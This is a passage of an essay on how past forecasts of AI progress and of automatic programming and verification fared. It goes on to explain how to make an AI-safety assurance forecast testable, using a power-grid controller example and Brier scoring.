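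Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 15 already failed predictions resembled the rest. This is weak evidence that the rest would fail too, because the failures were bound to come from the shorter-range forecasts. By 2012, a forecast made in 1970 could have failed only if it covered less than 42 years.

The collection was not a fair sample either. MIRI, the research institute where Sotala worked, later noted that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser examined 65 of the forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people who had answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, so the collection is almost no help in judging what researchers expected while deductive synthesis was stalling.

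More recent forecasts are easier to score because they answer questions written in advance. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon.

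By contrast, language models progressed faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts had expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts of particular abilities with what happened. Forecasters had expected AI to write standard sorting programs in Python by 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They had also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which did not happen.

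So AI forecasters have been wrong in both directions, about closely related abilities such as chatting and programming and about a different one, doing laundry. All of these studies are about what AI can do, and none scored forecasts of what people would be able to prove about it.

### Sceptics were wrong too

People who doubted automatic programming also made forecasts that have expired. Rich and Waters's 1992 remark about conversation in ordinary language described only the AI of their day, so it is not quite one of those forecasts.

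Rich and Waters did look ahead in another paper, *Knowledge-Intensive Software Engineering Tools* (1992), where they wrote that complete automation of programming was "not a realistic possibility in the foreseeable future". This held for about thirty years, then stopped being true of small programs within a few years, and nothing in the long record of correct scepticism showed that the change was near.

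The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a better record. He argued in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be weak, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Some of those statements are now false if read literally.

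De Millo and his colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they concluded from the failures of the 1970s that nobody could ever verify a useful system. Optimists tend to make a similar mistake when they assume that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy".

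Both mistakes are easy to make today. An optimist might treat a proof that a library never crashes as the first step towards a proof that an AI is safe. A sceptic might assume that domain knowledge and specifications will stay as hard to supply as they were in 1992, although language models have already made them easier to supply for ordinary software.

Armstrong and Sotala drew a useful distinction between goals that need only a lot of work and money, which they called grind, and goals that need a new insight. People can predict grind fairly well, but nobody knows when a new insight will come. In 1977, John McCarthy thought that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and gave a range of five to 500 years.

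Verifying more libraries, or the same libraries on other processors, now looks mostly like grind. The failures of the 1970s are weak evidence against forecasts of that work, because many of them came from a shortage of proof search that AI has largely ended. A formal definition of harm to people probably needs an insight. The old failures count for more against forecasts of such a definition because the obstacle that caused them remains, though we can't tell from them how long it will last. Armstrong and Sotala noted that even mathematicians, who can state exactly what they want to prove, seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem.

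### What a testable forecast has to include

Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy study of long-range forecasts found that old forecasts are hard to score because they were vague and rarely came with a confidence level. The information needed to check them was also sometimes hard to find, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

An assurance forecast has to name a kind of system, a guarantee and a date. To be testable in practice, it also needs to state its assumptions and name a judge. Here is how a vague forecast about an AI that controls a power grid could become a testable one:

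| Detail | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Advanced AI | A specific version of an AI controller that runs one region's grid |
| Property | It is safe | It causes a blackout with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per year, and costs no more to run than the present controller |
| Assumptions | None stated | Published limits on demand, weather and equipment failures, and a full list of the trusted base |
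| Date | Soon | December 31, 2031 |
| Judge | None | Three grid engineers whom both sides have accepted in advance |

The requirement about cost rules out a controller that prevents accidents by doing almost nothing. The assumptions matter because a proof is easy to find if the model leaves out storms, so the judges need to decide whether the published limits are realistic and whether the proof passes a checker. They also need a rule, like the one the bettors on the unpickable lock had, for what happens if nobody builds the controller.

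Readers can sometimes extract a testable prediction from a vague forecast. Armstrong and Sotala thought Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 needed no changes, but a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 first needed a careful reading to establish what would count as one. They warned against making the extracted prediction weaker or stronger than the original to help one side.

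If both sides give probabilities, they can be scored on the same event. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an optimist gives the grid controller a 60% chance of arriving on time and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it does, the optimist scores 0.16 and the sceptic about 0.90. If it doesn't, the optimist scores 0.36 and the sceptic 0.0025. One result could be luck, so a fair comparison would need many forecasts from each.
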